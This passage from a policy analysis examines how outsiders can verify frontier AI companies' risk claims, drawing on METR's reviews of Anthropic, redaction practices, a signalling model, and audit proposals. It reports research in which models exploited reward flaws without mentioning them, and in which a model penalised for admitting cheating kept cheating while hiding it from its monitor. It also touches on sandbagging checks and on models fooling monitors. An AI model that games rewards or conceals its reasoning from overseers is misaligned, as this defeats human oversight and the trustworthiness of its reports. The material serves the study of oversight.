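| GDPR | Explanation of the procedure "actually applied" | Up to €20m or 4% | Authority or court can see protected information | Company, if the result is intelligible |
| Regulation B (US) | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Damages; criminal penalties for knowingly lying to examiners | Federal examiners | Lender, guided by two sample methods |
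| US bank guidance (2011 text) | Independent review of models | None of its own | Bank examiners | Bank |
| California SB 53 | Published framework; risk summaries to the state | Up to $1m per violation | No required audit | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety protocols; incident reports | Up to $1m, then $3m | New state office | Developer |

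## How does this apply to what frontier AI companies tell their evaluators?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Their explanations are very different from a SHAP chart. A *system card*, published with a new model, describes how the company tested it. A *risk report* states how dangerous the company thinks its models are, including any that only its staff can use. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company may offer that text as evidence of what the model was doing.

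Evaluators of frontier models also care less about which features drive a score than about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A lender's auditor can fall back on approval rates, which anyone with the records can recompute, but evaluators of frontier models have few measures as reliable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, writes that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Companies do publish test results on their models' goals and behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

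### Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its answer?

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

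Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model relies on a forbidden cue. If a model that relies on the cue mentions it in a quarter of its transcripts, one transcript without a mention lowers the auditor's estimate only to 43%. Ten independent transcripts without a mention lower it to 5%. If the mention rate is 2%, ten such transcripts lower it only to 45%. The auditor also has to draw the transcripts itself, because a developer with thousands to choose from could find ten without a mention even if the model relies on the cue.

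Hints are an artificial set-up, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The method resembles searching for matched loan applicants who receive different decisions, and it can expose a false reason without access to the model's internals.

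METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes more encouraging results. METR repeated the hint test with hints of varying difficulty. When a hint was hard enough that the models had to work through it in writing, they nearly always showed that they had used it. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it can't plan something complicated that way so easily. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative about the dangerous behaviour evaluators worry about most. All of these models are now more than a year old, and the rates may be different for current ones.

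The developer can also change what the reasoning reveals. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. They then penalised the watched model during training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

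A company that offers a model's clean reasoning as evidence therefore has the same problem as a lender with a clean SHAP report. A badly behaved model can produce reasoning that looks as innocent as a well-behaved model's if its developer penalised incriminating reasoning, perhaps without meaning to hide anything. The reasoning is a verifiable message only if the auditor knows how the company trained the model.

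When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and reported that the answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. Asking the developer is a reasonable way to start, but it means trusting the company's account instead of the model's. The checklist does at least put specific statements on record that later evidence could contradict.

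### Anthropic's August report and its private version

METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The reports include a claim about how much AI speeds up the company's own AI research, which matters because models that help to build their successors could become dangerous faster than anyone can prepare. METR (2026) judged in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this speedup. It objected in particular to a staff survey because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by 19%.

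In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

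The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so this was not falsification. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company considered a figure above two plausible. In this report's terms, Anthropic chose the more reassuring of two defensible descriptions. An outsider could not tell, because both descriptions fit the public text.

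In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said this was based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

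### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR published the review on 5 November 2026 alongside its larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the study at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

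Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself caused about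 80% of the acceleration.

METR relied more on evidence it could not show than on these numbers, so a reader who has only the numbers might reasonably doubt the headline. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

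METR has made similar statements about other evaluations. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted and said that none of it affected the conclusions. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

| Evaluation | What METR said about withheld evidence |
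|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | Checklist details, longer extracts of reasoning and some context; no effect on conclusions |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | No specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied heavily on non-public evidence |
| Pilot study at four companies, early 2026 | Nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report says so |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Most of the evidence it found most informative |

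METR acknowledges when redactions don't matter, so readers can take it seriously when it says they do. But a company can avoid a conspicuous redaction by never putting the evidence in the document. In the February case, Anthropic's report summarised internal data instead of redacting anything, and METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying data was justified.

### When a warning helps a rival

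Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a disclosure cost of the kind that Verrecchia modelled, except that the cost depends on what competitors could learn from the evidence. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses the case of a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence that a capability is dangerous. If the laboratory publishes a warning, others can defend themselves, for instance by patching software. But advanced laboratories find dangerous capabilities more often, so the warning also gives a rival evidence that the laboratory is ahead and a reason to speed up.

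Suppose that 60% of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced, and that a rival speeds up after a warning if it is at least 50% sure the sender is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory's payoff falls by 2 and a less advanced one's by 1, because the advanced laboratory has a bigger lead to lose. A warning raises the sender's payoff by b, but preparing it lowers that payoff by k, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 8. If x is the probability that the rival speeds up after a warning, an advanced laboratory warns when k is below b − 2x, and a less advanced one warns when k is below b − x.

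When b = 2, the rival reacts half the time in equilibrium. If it never reacted, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. A warning would leave the rival 60% sure that the sender is advanced, so it would speed up. If the rival always reacted, no advanced laboratory would warn, and speeding up would be pointless. The table also shows what happens if someone, perhaps a regulator, raises b to 3 by rewarding warnings.

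| | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Less advanced laboratories that warn | 18.8% | 28.1% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Hazards that lead to a warning and a faster rival | 7.5% | 16.9% |

The reward produces 50% more warnings but more than doubles the number of times the rival speeds up. Someone who checked only whether the warnings were accurate, or which kind of laboratory sent them, would notice nothing wrong. Ding also finds that when a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even though they provoke the rival. Rewards can undo this reduction. In the model, rewards reduce accident risk only up to a limit, and only when the laboratory has little of its own to lose from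 an accident.

The model fits the METR case only partly. In the model, a warning certifies only a hazard, whereas METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research, so its report gave rivals direct information about the company's progress. If anything, this increases the harm to Anthropic from publishing the details. The model supports Anthropic's reason for withholding them to that extent, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same economically sound reason.

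Evaluators also can't tell much about how advanced a laboratory is from its silence. In the example with b = 2, 62% of the laboratories that find a hazard and keep quiet are advanced, barely above the original 60%. Most laboratories of both kinds stay silent because a warning is expensive to prepare.

### What can an outsider infer from the redactions?

METR's statement removes much of the usual worry that a silent sender is hiding bad news, at least for the evidence METR saw. An outsider knows that the evidence exists, that it mattered, and that METR considered it in reaching a conclusion Anthropic did not control. If the redacted evidence had strongly contradicted that conclusion, an honest evaluator could not have reached it.

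An outsider could also estimate how strong the hidden evidence was if the evaluator published three probabilities: what it believed at the start, what it would believe from the public evidence alone, and what it believes after seeing everything. Bayes' rule in odds form is

final odds = starting odds × L_public × L_hidden,

where each L is the factor by which that evidence changes the odds. Suppose an evaluator started at 25% (odds of 1 to 3), would have reached 40% on the public evidence (2 to 3), and finished at 75% (3 to 1). The public evidence then doubled the odds, and the hidden evidence multiplied them by 4.5. A reader who started at 50% and trusted the evaluator's judgement should end at 90%.

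The evaluator's starting belief makes a large difference. If the evaluator had started at 50% and the public evidence had still doubled the odds, a final belief of 75% would mean that the hidden evidence multiplied the odds by only 1.5. The same reader should then end at 75%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests that the evidence that changed their minds was fairly strong. Publishing the three numbers would reveal little that a competitor could use.

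The calculation still assumes that the evaluator's reading of the evidence is sound. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have judged it much weaker or stronger. For this reason, Cotra argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, companies can choose a friendly evaluator over a careful one without outsiders being able to tell the difference.

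A description of redactions also doesn't cover what the evaluator never saw. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. After an earlier review, METR conceded that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gave the August report a moderately positive verdict, but only on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

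If a company says it is withholding material to keep it from rivals, others can test that reason by asking to read the material in confidence. A British parliamentary committee is now doing this with Anthropic. The committee asked for the full METR report, and the company refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, wrote that the omitted material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that omitting it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

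If fear of competitors fully explains the redactions, a secure confidential reading should do Anthropic little harm. A refusal would therefore be more informative than the redactions were, though not conclusive, since members of a parliamentary committee may leak and other legislatures would probably ask for the same access. Ding gives another reason to build confidential channels, which is that rivals speed up much less often after each public warning when laboratories can also report in confidence.

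### Insiders as a source

An evaluator can also learn about missing evidence from the people who produced it. METR's interviews at Anthropic served partly as a check on the data. Interviews work only if employees feel free to talk, but a company can't redact what they have already told an evaluator.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who considered talking to METR part of the job, said OpenAI objected to the manner of those communications.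 In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't settle which account is right, but what the remaining employees believe matters more to an evaluator. If they think a frank conversation with METR could end their careers, they will say less, and the evaluator will learn mainly what management wants it to know. Their silence will also be hard to interpret, because the evaluator can't tell an employee with nothing to report from one who is afraid to speak. A written agreement on what staff may tell an evaluator would let employees know in advance which conversations were safe, while still letting the company protect its secrets.

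### Proposals for auditing frontier companies

Charnock and colleagues propose questions about the models that a company uses for its own research and engineering, covering the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards around them and the rules for staff. A company would report, for example, what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, how long its models work without human direction, and whether it has tried to make a model consistently fool its monitors. It would report benchmark scores after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive details.

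A fixed list of questions mainly prevents withholding, because a blank answer is easy to see. It does less to prevent selective reporting. One question asks for scores on a few public benchmarks that the company considers especially relevant, which gives it the same choice that the 30 compliant lenders and their 70 non-compliant competitors exploited earlier. Regulators should instead name the benchmarks and settings, and require companies to report every run. Someone also has to check the answers, because the list does nothing to stop false ones.

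*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that independent auditors verify companies' safety and security claims and assess their systems and practices against standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. It defines four assurance levels, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the levels to judge how much protection against falsification an audit offers. METR's work at Anthropic was unusually deep by current standards, but it still depended on the company's cooperation.

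Cotra worries that it is too early to emphasize verification, because companies don't yet make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra would rather have outside investigators choose the important questions and produce new evidence about them. This deals with selection better than checking a company's own report does, because the company no longer chooses the topic. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only verified the company's description of those systems could have found it accurate and still missed the vulnerabilities.

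Both approaches are needed, because an investigator who chooses the questions can still receive false data, and an auditor with excellent access can use it to confirm claims that were never in doubt. Neither does much to stop a company from withholding information from the public if the company can redact the results, so an agreement should let the evaluator describe every important redaction, as METR's did.

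The company also still decides which evaluators get access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and METR's refusal of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. But an evaluator that hopes to return next year may hesitate to offend the company even if it is unpaid. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators itself and giving them a legal right of access, which would also let the regulator read the evidence that the public cannot.
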